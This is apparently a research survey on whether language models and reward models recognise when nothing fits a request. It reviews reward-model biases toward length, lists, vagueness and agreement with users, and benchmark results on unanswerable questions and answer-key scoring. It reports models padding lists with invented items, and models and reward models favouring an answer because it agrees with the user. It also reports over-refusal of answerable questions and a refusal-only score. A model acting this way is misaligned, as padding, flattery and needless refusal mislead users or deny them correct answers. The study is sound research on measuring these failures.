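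The record of graders' choices shows which reply won but not why. If longer replies won more often because they contained more useful information, a reward model can fit much of the record by scoring length itself. This works on ordinary requests, where longer replies tend to be more useful, but it fails when the best reply is one word. Researchers had documented a preference for longer replies by 2023, and developers have been trying to correct it since.

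Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the effect by grouping test pairs by which reply was longer. The reward model FsfairX picked the better reply 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one and 77.9% when it was the shorter one. A second reward model, GRM, showed almost no difference, so not all reward models have this weakness.

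Their example is a question about why leaves change colour. FsfairX scored a long, neatly formatted reply about a made-up "autumn hormone" above a short, correct one. The gap was only 0.016 points, which the formula converts to a predicted win rate of 50.4%. Scoring the two replies almost equally is still a poor result, because one of them is false.

### Length, list format and vagueness against human judgement

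Longer replies often differ from shorter ones in other ways, so a fair test has to change one feature at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer with more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The final pair consisted of the two rewrites, so signs of rewriting could not explain a difference in score.

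Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The models' scores contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, but the rate varied greatly between features.

The reward models favoured the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time, while people favoured it 33.7% of the time. People could also call a tie, which a reward model cannot do in practice, but only 11 of the 100 pairs ended in a tie or a split vote.

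The reward models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. This preference for lists could put a true empty answer at a disadvantage, because "none" has nothing to arrange in a list. Collecting more human judgements of the same kind would not remove the preference, since people share it.

The vagueness pairs most resemble padding. GPT-4o was told to make one version sound comprehensive by mentioning more related topics without enough detail. The other version covered one topic in more depth at roughly the same length. The reward models favoured the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Because the lengths were similar, making more points in less detail seems to raise the score by itself.

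There are two reasons for caution about that result. The questions were about language research, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged these pairs themselves instead of hiring people as they did for the other features. The result also concerns vague claims rather than false entries, so a reward model that tolerates vagueness might still give a low score to a list of requests that includes "Thanks, Alan".

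The training data explains part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one reply was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models also amplified the patterns they learned. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a reply having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

When general-purpose assistants replaced the reward model as the judge, their judgements also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. The assistants were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all old models by late 2026.

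### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers of more recent reward models have selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and some seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words and a right one of about 171. A language model then expanded the right solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model with no length bias would pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often at either length.

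| Reward model | Picked the right solution when it was concise | Picked it when it was verbose | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

All four newer models did worse when the right solution was verbose. DeBERTa did far better, but only because it favoured the longer text. When the solutions were of similar length, it did no better than chance.

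This experiment is weak evidence on whether newer reward models favour a bare "none", because its shortest solutions ran to well over a hundred words and showed their working. Whether a model favours shorter or longer replies can also depend on the material. On a broad set of chat, safety and reasoning replies, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer replies higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, though the longer replies in that set may simply have been better.

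Hedging had a more consistent effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. On multiple-choice maths questions, the five reward models scored the hedged right answer higher only 25% to 47% of the time. Across four sets of questions, hedging lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Null results often need a qualification such as "none in the folders I searched", and a reward model with this bias could score that reply below a confident list of wrong items.

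Reward models may also favour answers that agree with the user, and a request for "the three errors in this paragraph" implies that three errors exist. In another experiment, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model had previously ranked correctly. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Corrections and their side effects

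The simplest correction is to subtract a little from the score for every character. Shinoda and colleagues report that such a penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better reply was shorter, and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% on the others.

A more complex method, which estimates the effect of length and removes it, did less well on a different test. It raised the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the worse reply had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better reply did. Overall accuracy did not change.

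Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither reply showed a given bias, rewrote the losing reply so that it did, and trained the reward model to keep scoring it lower. The model's disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness, the feature nearest to padding. It fell by 3.4 points for length, too little to distinguish from chance. It rose slightly for structure and for agreeing with the user, also within the range of chance.

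A third approach adjusts the reward model's internal activity after training. Fein and colleagues averaged this activity over verbose answers and over concise ones, used the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model computed a score. AllenAI-Llama-8B then picked the correct solution 75.5% of the time when it was verbose, up from 56.2%, with almost no change when it was concise. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. It did not work for agreement with the user, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right.

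#### Moving the bias instead of removing it

Penalising length can shorten an assistant's replies but make it worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small assistant, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

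A likely reason is that hedges take up space and reward models already score them poorly, so a model under pressure to be brief drops them first. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that penalising length is a risky way to reduce padding, because the penalty lowers the score as much for a true item as for a false one. An assistant could respond by leaving out true items, or by giving short lists of false ones with more confidence.

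Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of replies cannot show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even when the true quality of every reply is known. Testing this requires using the corrected reward model to train a model or select replies, then measuring other features of the resulting replies. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, including the method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares several authors with the survey. None reports enough evidence of this kind.

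#### Choosing corrections for each set of data

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most recent of these corrections. The method changes only the last step of the reward model, where a set of weights turns internal activity into a score. It first learns which internal patterns go with features such as length, formatting, confidence and hedging, and prepares an adjustment to the weights for each feature. On new data, it estimates which features influence the scores most and applies the adjustments for those features, without requiring labels that show which replies are better.

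Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test of bias and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. On a third, where style and human preference conflict, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is a large gain, but the models are still only about as accurate as guessing on this third test, whose pairs most resemble a choice between a plain "none" and an impressive list.

Liu and colleagues also used one of the corrected reward models to train two small assistants. The average reply from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the corrected one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the shorter replies slightly higher in quality. The second assistant, Llama-3.2-3B, also became less wordy, at about the same quality. The main comparison does not cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that got worse under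 the length penalty.

### A paired test for true empty answers

None of these studies compares a correct "none" with a plausible padded list, so the link between reward-model bias and empty answers is an inference. The results on vagueness and hedging suggest that the padded list would often score higher, but those on newer reward models suggest that a short reply might, perhaps even when it wrongly says there is nothing to list.

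Measuring this would not be difficult. The tester needs documents with known answer sets and several kinds of paired replies:

| Document and request | Reply that should score higher | Reply that should score lower | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No items | "None." | A padded list | Whether a true empty answer wins |
| No items | "None", with an explanation as long as the list | The same padded list | Whether length explains the first result |
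| No items | "I don't think there are any." | The same padded list | Whether hedging costs the true answer its lead |
| Several items | The correct list | "None." | Whether a false empty answer loses |
| Two items, but the user asks for five | The two items, with a note that there are no more | The two items and three padded ones | Whether the stated count outweighs the facts |

Each row needs its own accuracy score. A reward model that always favours the longer reply would get every pair wrong in the first row and every pair right in the fourth. Averaging those two rows would give 50%, which looks like random error and hides the complete failure on empty documents.

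Barali and Paudel's 105 empty documents would be a good starting point, because models have already written padded lists for them. Real padding is a harder test than entries a researcher makes up, since much of it is text from the document. The reward model's input must include the document as well as the request, because the right reply depends on both. One model should also rewrite both replies in each pair, because Fein and colleagues found that the writing styles of particular language models slightly affect reward models' scores.

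People should judge the same pairs with the document in front of them. If they also choose the padded list, the problem is partly in the human judgements, and a reward model that learned from them perfectly would repeat it. If they choose "none" and the reward model does not, the developer can add such pairs to the training data, including the pairs from the fourth row so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour "none" everywhere. The developer would then have to train an assistant with the new reward model and count its true and false empty answers, because good results on the pairs alone would not show how the assistant behaves.

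## What tests with unanswerable questions show

Researchers have tested for years whether language models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Few of these tests ask for a list, but together the tests provide most of the evidence on whether a model can tell when nothing fits a request. Some cover closed models, which Barali and Paudel did not test.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

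SQuAD 2.0 is the best-known test of this kind. The original SQuAD had about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, all answerable from the text. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added more than 50,000 questions that the passages cannot answer, worded to look like the answerable ones. A model that picks the phrase closest to the question's keywords will get many of these wrong.

In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested five models on 10,000 of the questions, about half of them unanswerable. The models had to return either an answer or an empty list, so the format always allowed an honest response, unlike the required fields in Usman's experiments.

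| Model | Answered an unanswerable question | Returned nothing for an answerable one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 2.1% |

The two closed models, which both already have successors, answered far fewer of the unanswerable questions than the open-weight models did and withheld only slightly more real answers.

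Even 8.5% may be too high. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, read each passage, question and answer without seeing the official label. It accepted 90% of Claude's answers to the supposedly unanswerable questions and 92% of Gemini's. If it was right every time, fewer than 50 of each model's 5,010 replies to these questions (under 1%) were mistakes. But it may have been too lenient, and no person checked its verdicts. It also didn't check the questions that the models had declined. The true rate for these two models could be from almost zero to about one in ten.

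Training reduced the errors of the open-weight models. After one pass over 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered 5.4% of unanswerable questions, and Llama 3 8B went from answering 51.1% to 11.9%. Sekharan and colleagues report only the trained models' total failures on answerable questions, so it is unclear whether these models also withheld more real answers. The total was about 6% for the two Llama models, so they withheld answers to at most about 6% of the answerable questions.

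The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are deliberately confusing. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, a test whose unanswerable questions come from searches that happened to fail. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article. A search system then fetched up to ten passages for each question, and annotators marked whether any passage held the answer. For example, when someone asked what the AC button on a calculator stands for, the search found the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button.

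Models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". When no passage contained the answer, the Llama 2 and Orca 2 models replied "yes" more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 35.5% of the time. Mixtral made this mistake least often, 17.4% of the time, but it also missed the answer in over 40% of the cases where a passage contained it.

Changing the prompt mostly replaced one error with the other. When Thakur and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the prompt, Mistral 7B missed fewer real answers (10.3% instead of 25.5%), but its false "yes" replies rose from 40.0% to 55.9%. Asking for an explanation first reduced false "yes" replies but made the model miss more real answers. These models are old, but the result shows why a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. With only unanswerable ones, asking for an explanation would have looked like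 a pure improvement.

"I don't know" is also an odd reply to require. A model that has read all ten passages can say that none of them answers the question, which is a claim about the passages rather than an abstention. Orca-2-7B sometimes wrote "No, answer is not present" instead, which describes the situation better.

### Requests for more items than exist

The test closest to an ordinary list request is one of the nine tasks in *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025). It has 1,084 prompts, such as "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'". No continent's name contains that letter. The prompts use 13 fixed lists, including planets, US states, chemical elements and days of the week, and ask for entries that contain, start with or end with a given letter. They always ask for more entries than meet the condition, so the correct answer is sometimes an empty list and sometimes one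 shorter than requested. The standard prompt also tells the model to give only the list, and to write "no response" if it cannot answer.

To score a reply, a program first looks for signs of a refusal. If it finds none, a language model extracts the entries and the program compares them with the correct ones. Ravichander and colleagues ran a second task on the same 13 lists. They asked how many entries meet the condition and then asked for all of them, without ever suggesting a number.

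| Model | Refused the oversized request | Wrong entries when it gave a list anyway | Wrong entries when the prompt gave no number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 68% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 80% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5% | 88% | 78% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but some of the replies show how a model can pad a list. When the prompt asked for three planets ending in "a", Llama 3 70B listed "Alba; Neptuna; Pluta". When it asked for 41 US states ending in "b", the same model objected that there were only four and named Alabama, Alaska, Delaware and Nebraska, none of which ends in "b". A grader who checked only for an objection to the number would have passed this reply, even though the model still padded the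 list.

The last column suggests that an oversized request was not the main cause of the wrong entries, since the models made almost as many errors when the prompt gave no number. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the first leaves out prompts that a model refused and the second counts a wrong total as a wrong entry. But a model that lists Delaware as ending in "b" has trouble with spelling, which is hard for language models because they process text in pieces longer than a letter. Barali and Paudel provide better evidence on the effect of a stated number, since they compared the same documents with and without one.

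#### A score that rewards only refusals

Ravichander and colleagues combine their measurements into a utility score. On the oversized requests, a refusal gets one point and any other reply gets zero.

One of Ravichander and colleagues' prompts asks for seven continents ending in "a". Counting Australia as a continent, six of the usual seven do. A reply listing only those six would be the best possible within the prompt's rules, but it would score zero, the same as RedPajama 7B's actual reply, which included "Atlantida" and "Arabasia". "No response" would score a full point, although it leaves out six correct items. The researchers also report the share of wrong entries separately, and the six-item list would have none. But they acknowledge that none of their measures tracks whether a reply is complete, so a list of one correct continent would do just as well.

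The program can also score a plain "none" incorrectly. It counts a reply as a refusal if the reply is empty, or if it contains the words "no response" or a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "Unfortunately," or "There doesn't seem to be". The published phrases don't include "none" or "there are no". A model that correctly said "None" about the continents with a "v" would therefore count as having answered and score zero, while a padded list that began with "Sorry" would count as a refusal and score a point. How often this happened is unknown.

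The second task is a better test of true empty answers. Its 1,014 prompts cover every combination of the 13 lists, the three conditions and the 26 letters, and many combinations match nothing. Every day of the week ends in "y", for example, so the correct count for any other final letter is zero. A model that answers "0" gets full marks, and a refusal gets none. When asked for the months that start with "i", OLMo 7B gave a count of one and then named January, April, July and October. The results combine the empty cases with the others, so they don't show how often a model correctly said zero.

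### Questions with a flaw added

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that the strongest models tested could already answer from a supplied text. Language models then rewrote the question or the text to introduce a flaw, following 176 recipes in six categories. The flaw might be an ambiguous word, two conflicting figures, a missing fact, a false assumption, a mismatch in the level of detail, or a request for an opinion where the text gives only facts. A rewritten case stayed in the test only if all four models that checked it approved it. Because the models could answer the original question, a failure on the rewritten case is probably due to the flaw.

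Each model had to answer or return a code for the question's specific flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the flawed questions when there was one passage, at 73.0%. With several documents it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%.

These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its refusals. Models tended to choose "missing information" whatever the flaw was. A user who has asked for something that does not exist would then look for another document instead of correcting the question.

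GPT-4o also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. The answerable questions in the test have a mild flaw that a competent reader can resolve, so models are more likely to refuse them than ordinary questions. Across all the models, those that wrongly answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to wrongly refuse more answerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78. Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed the prompt.

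### Things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and the one with the newest Gemini models. It has 62,411 names of things that do not exist. A program made some by joining parts of real words. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". It made others by attaching a name to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

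Jung and Gonen discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and assumed that the remaining names did not exist. This applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to a large part of the web. The assumption is not quite safe, because a web search on a sample of the names suggested that 4.6% do exist, but removing those names did not change the findings.

The models did far worse when the question assumed that an invented term was real. The table gives the share of replies that treated the term as real.

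| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

In Kaplan's terms, "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" presupposes that there is such a field. Gemini 3.6 Flash could usually tell that a term was doubtful when the question raised that possibility, but much less often when it did not. On questions that did not raise the possibility, the newer Flash models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are Google's smaller models from before Gemini 4, and they had no web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with search often recognise an invented name, but did not measure this.

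One kind of prompt, which is almost a list request, asks for the three entities most similar to an invented term. The model has to recognize that the term is invented before it looks for anything to list. Models did worse on these prompts, and on prompts about a term's origin or uses, than on questions about a date or place. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions allow a wider range of plausible answers, which would also apply to most list requests.

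#### What a refusal can hide

Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined to treat the name as real, and found that 11 (17%) contained an invented or incorrect claim about something else. Qwen 3 8B, for example, reported no knowledge of a "Delta Air train crash" but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. A list can fail in the same way if an assistant correctly writes "none" and then adds false "related" items, which a grader who stops reading at "none" would miss.

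A model may also refuse only because it knows little about the subject. Across eight models, the rate of declining to answer about invented names correlated strongly with the rate for real but rare names (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). The models seem to have declined because the names were unfamiliar, not because they were invented. An assistant that answers from memory may therefore wrongly give empty answers on obscure topics, where the user is least able to notice the error.

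### Whether reasoning helps

The broadest test of this kind is *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary details, and others rest on false assumptions, ask for opinions or rely on outdated information. The test covers 20 models from 2025 or earlier. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate of abstention by 24% on average. The rate fell even in maths and science, which the extra training had covered. A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) raised the rate but did not eliminate the weakness.

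A plausible explanation is that reasoning training uses only problems that have solutions, so a model learns that continued effort always leads to an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examines this weakness with maths problems, half of them unsolvable, and scores separately whether a model answers "I don't know" and whether it gives the right reason. Separate scores are useful because a model can identify a problem as unsolvable in its reasoning and still give a number at the end. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned a shortage of items in its reasoning and then padded the list.

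The evidence that giving a model more time to think helps is weaker than the evidence for training it to reason. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, up to 4,096 additional reasoning tokens improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusals by less than one percentage point. Jung and Gonen found that gpt-oss-20b invented a meaning for 54.8% of unreal terms with low reasoning effort and 41.0% with medium effort. But the 41.0% figure excludes about a fifth of the medium-effort replies, which ran out of room before reaching an answer. If all of those had ended in an invention, the medium-effort rate would have been about 53%, almost the same as the low-effort rate.

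### How far these results apply to lists

The tests differ in what they accept as a correct reply, and for list requests this matters more than their size.

| Test | Why the request cannot be met | Reply that earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage lacks the answer | An empty list |
| NoMIRACL | None of up to ten passages has the answer | "I don't know" |
| HALoGEN, oversized requests | There are too few items, or none | A refusal |
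| HALoGEN, counting | Often nothing matches | The correct count, including "0" |
| *AbstentionBench* | Several reasons, including false assumptions | Declining, or pointing out the fault |
| RefusalBench | Someone has added a flaw | The code for that flaw |
| PhantomBench | The thing does not exist | Any reply that does not treat it as real |

Only the counting task clearly requires the model to claim that an answer set is empty. SQuAD 2.0 comes close, but its empty list means only that one passage lacks the answer, which may exist elsewhere. None of the tests gives full credit to a model that returns two items when the user asked for five.

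The results probably carry over to requests where a document contains nothing of the kind requested. In both cases the model has to read a text full of related material and recognise that none of it fits. The open-weight models that Sekharan and colleagues ran without extra training answered 29% to 51% of the unanswerable questions, and Barali and Paudel's models listed something for about a third of the empty documents. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the rates are roughly similar. If the similarity holds, the much lower rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that strong closed models are also less likely to list items when none fit, though nobody has yet confirmed this on real list requests.

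The results carry over much less well to short lists. A model decides only once, at the start, whether to refuse. In a list, it has to decide after every entry whether another one exists, and by then it has already written several in the same format. A model could be good at the first kind of decision and poor at the second. Llama 3 70B's reply about the four states shows that a model can even identify the user's number as wrong and still fail to stop at the right point.

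Tuning a model on these tests could also make its short lists worse. If asked for seven continents ending in "a", a model trained on HALoGEN's utility score would reply "no response", and the user would get none of the six correct names. The same prompts could make a better test, because the program already has the correct entries for each one. The test could give full credit for listing exactly those entries, and credit "none" only when there are none.

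## Writing reference answers and scoring lists that may be empty

A test can reward a correct "none" only if its answer key marks empty answer sets consistently and its scoring program has a rule for them. Published tests often have problems with one or the other, and the choice of scoring rule can change which of two models scores higher.

### "Zero" or "not answerable"

Zhang found an inconsistent answer key while correcting MMLongBench-Doc, a test with 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. In the original test, 287 questions begin with "how many". The key gives "0" for 14 of them, which ask about things the document doesn't show, such as tigers or airplanes. It gives "Not answerable" for 56 others, some of which have almost the same form. For one brochure, the key gives "0" for the number of dogs and cats on one page but "Not answerable" for the number of people wearing sunglasses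 on another.

A model that habitually answers "there are none" loses marks on the 56 questions, and one that habitually declines loses marks on the 14, though neither habit has much to do with how well the model reads.

Zhang reviewed all 208 questions with the key "Not answerable" and decided to accept "0" or "none" as well for 14 of them, separate from the 14 that already had "0". To qualify, a question had to name a page, photograph, chart or other container that exists, and ask about something verifiably absent from it. For example, one street photograph shows three cars and a box truck, and clearly contains no bicycle.

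Zhang lists four cases in which a set looks empty but "none" would claim too much:

| Case | Example | Problem with "none" |
|---|---|---|
| The container is missing | A question about pages 200 to 205 of a shorter document | There are no such pages to look at |
| The subject never appears | A question about Beijing in a survey of media in Nepal | The survey did not cover Beijing |
| The question asks what is missing from something, with no limit on the candidates | Icons that do not appear in a status bar | The list of absent icons has no end |
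| The set is short but not empty | "Another two companies" when there is only one | One item exists |

The second case is the hardest to apply, because a tiger that isn't in a brochure also "never appears". The difference seems to be whether the source would show the thing if it were there. A page shows everything printed on it, but a survey of Nepal wouldn't include Beijing whatever the facts were. Min and colleagues' condition that evidence must cover the whole question leads to the same distinction.

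Reviewers twice missed the one remaining company, so Zhang recommends accepting "none" as a correct answer only after a program has confirmed that the candidate set is empty. An answer key that is wrongly empty is unusually hard to notice later, because the scoring keeps marking a wrong answer as right without flagging it.

Zhang's solution is fair to models, but the 14 changed keys accept both "not answerable" and "none", so they cannot show whether a model recognised that the set was empty. A test of true empty answers should accept only "none" when both conditions hold.

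The corrected key is also still weakest on the questions closest to list requests. Zhang fully checked the questions that involve looking up, comparing or calculating facts, but not those that ask for a count or a list. On about 95 of the count and list questions, a capable system's answer differs from the key, and Zhang could not prove the key wrong.

### When annotators disagree

People who read the same document may disagree about whether it contains an answer. *TyDI QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) settles such disagreements by majority vote. The test has about 28,000 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa, each paired with a Wikipedia article that may or may not contain the answer. Three annotators labelled each question in the development and test sets. If at least two found no answer, the scoring program discards any answer the third gave. If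 only one found no answer, the program discards that label and keeps the other two.

A model gets credit for matching any label that remains after the vote. Without the vote, it could score a point for "no answer" whenever a single annotator overlooked the answer.

The vote can also remove a wrong answer. For the question of when Ukraine adopted its first constitution, one annotator chose 28 June, which the article mentions only as Constitution Day. The other two found no answer, so the date did not count.

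A vote among annotators is a poor rule for lists because it gives finding nothing the same weight as finding an item. Two annotators who found nothing may both have missed the same line, especially in articles that run to tens of thousands of characters. An annotator who found an item can point to it, and the others should check it before anyone discards it.

The "no answer" label in this test also covers some questions that do have answers. Annotators had to use it when no single stretch of text, and no plain yes or no, answered the question. Riley and colleagues had also removed tables, long lists and infoboxes from the articles, so an answer that appeared only in a table counted as missing. This is reasonable for testing reading, but the label would not work as a reference answer of "none".

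### A labelling procedure

These two tests suggest the following procedure for writing the key to a list test:

1. Define what counts as an item before anyone reads the documents. In AKBC's 2026 contest, for example, the definition of a land border excludes sea borders, which settles in advance whether Russia borders Japan.
2. Identify the container, and check that it exists and covers what the request asks about. If it doesn't, the key should name what is missing instead of saying "none".
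3. Ask at least two people to list the items separately and to record where in the document each one appears.
4. Combine everything they found, add the entries that a few different models propose, and rule on each candidate.
5. Mark the set as empty only after a program has confirmed that no accepted candidate remains. If the condition is mechanical, such as "contacts with a phone number", the program should search the document as well.
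6. Use separate labels for "none", "the source does not say" and "the thing does not exist", even if the scoring program later treats some of them alike.

The models' entries in step 4 help because people tend to miss items. Zhang found most of the errors in MMLongBench-Doc by examining confident answers that had scored zero. These errors included 14 questions with the key "Not answerable" whose documents contained an answer, and only two with the opposite error. The method partly explains this imbalance, since a confident answer draws attention to items missing from the key. The method would rarely reveal an item that both the key and the models had missed.

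The check in step 5 is also weaker for conditions that need judgement. A program can confirm that nobody accepted any sentence in an email as a request, but not that those judgements were correct.

### Keys that combine "none" and "unknown"

The AKBC contest, the source of the Mauritius example, shows why step 6 matters. It continues the LM-KBC series, which began in 2022. Entrants' systems receive a subject and a relation, such as a person and "city of death", and have to return every matching item, of which there may be none, one or many. The 2026 contest had six relations, three of which allowed an empty list: a country's land neighbours, the exchanges where a company's shares trade, and the city where a person died. The systems had to answer from memory, without searching the web.

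For the city of death, the answer key is empty if the person is still alive or if no city is known. "None" is true of a living person. A person whose place of death is unrecorded often died in a city, so "none" might be false, but the contest still marks it as correct.

An empty answer from an entrant's system can also have either of these two meanings. Tym (2026) asked in *Submission process for LM-KBC 2026 Shared Task* what to submit when a model doesn't know the answer. Simon Razniewski, one of the organisers, replied: "Please output an empty prediction if unsure." This is sensible for building a database, where a wrong entry often does more harm than a missing one. But it means that a system gets full marks on a living person both when the model has learned that the person is alive and when it has no information about them.

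These scores therefore measure how accurate the resulting database would be, not whether a model can recognise an empty set. *REAP* (2026) describes an entry with a separate step for deciding whether a list should be empty, but even a perfect score on the empty cases would not show whether that step had detected that no answers exist or only that the model could not recall any. To test this, the contest would need to accept "none" and "unknown" as different replies and use an answer key that distinguishes them.

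### Precision, recall and F1 when a list is empty

A scoring program needs a rule for each case in which the usual formulas divide by zero. Kalo, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *LM-KBC 2023*, give this one:

| Answer set | Model's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has items | Has items | Usual formula | Usual formula | Usual formula |
| Has items | Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | Has items | 0 | 1 | 0 |
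| Empty | Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program scores each query separately and averages the results. The 2026 scorer treats F1 the same way, according to *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), which describes another entry. If S is the model's list, G the answer set and T the number of correct matches, then F1 is 2T / (|S| + |G|) when both have items, 1 when both are empty, and 0 when only one is empty.

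The rule works well for F1 because a correct empty answer gets full marks, while adding items to a list that should be empty and wrongly giving an empty answer both score zero. But it makes the precision and recall columns misleading, because an empty reply always gets perfect precision, and any reply gets perfect recall when the reference list is empty.

Empty replies can greatly raise average precision. In LM-KBC (2024), the small model Llama 3 8B named a city of death for 58 of 100 people, 16 of them correctly, and returned nothing for the other 42. Each empty reply counted as perfectly precise, so the model's average precision was (42 + 16) / 100, or 0.58, although only 28% of the cities it named were correct.

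Average recall can overstate a model's performance just as much. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that its baseline had a recall of 0.65 but an F1 of 0.08 when naming the city where a person died. Most of that recall came from people whose answer set was empty, for whom recall is 1 even if the model names a city.

The averages can also look like a mistake. In *Test subject entities released*, a discussion thread from the first LM-KBC contest (2022), an entrant reported an average precision of 0.63 and an average recall of 0.65 on the instruments that musicians play, but an F1 of 0.46. The entrant expected 0.64, the harmonic mean of the two averages. The organisers explained that the program calculates F1 for each subject and then averages the results. A subject with perfect precision and no recall adds to the average precision but not to the average F1.

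#### Errors in scoring programs

Empty lists also cause ordinary software faults. In July 2022 the organisers changed their script to handle empty answer sets and replaced the word "NONE" in the data with an empty list (Nguyen, 2022, *Announcement*). Eleven days later the script crashed on an entry that contained a null value. In MMLongBench-Doc, an empty list in the answer key made the original scoring program fail, so no reply to that question could score.

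Scoring errors that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. In June 2026 an entrant found that the AKBC leaderboard gave an F1 of 0.551 for predictions that had scored 0.559 on the entrant's own computer. Precision on one relation was 0.34 on the leaderboard and 0.25 locally. The entrant suspected that the two programs treated empty predictions differently (Bui, 2026, *Discrepancy in metrics between local and leaderboard*). The organisers fixed the problem without saying what had caused it.

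Anyone who writes such a program should test it on all four combinations in the table above before scoring a model. They should also test it on the different ways a model might express an empty list, including empty brackets, a blank string, a null value and the word "none".

### How the scoring rule can change the winner

Suppose a test has ten queries. Four have an empty answer set, and six have exactly one correct item.

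- Model A correctly answers "none" to the four empty queries. It answers three of the other six correctly and returns nothing for the remaining three.
- Model B answers all six correctly but adds one false item to each of the four empty queries.

Under the rule above, A scores 1 on seven queries and 0 on three, so its average F1 is 0.70. B scores 1 on six and 0 on four, so its average is 0.60.

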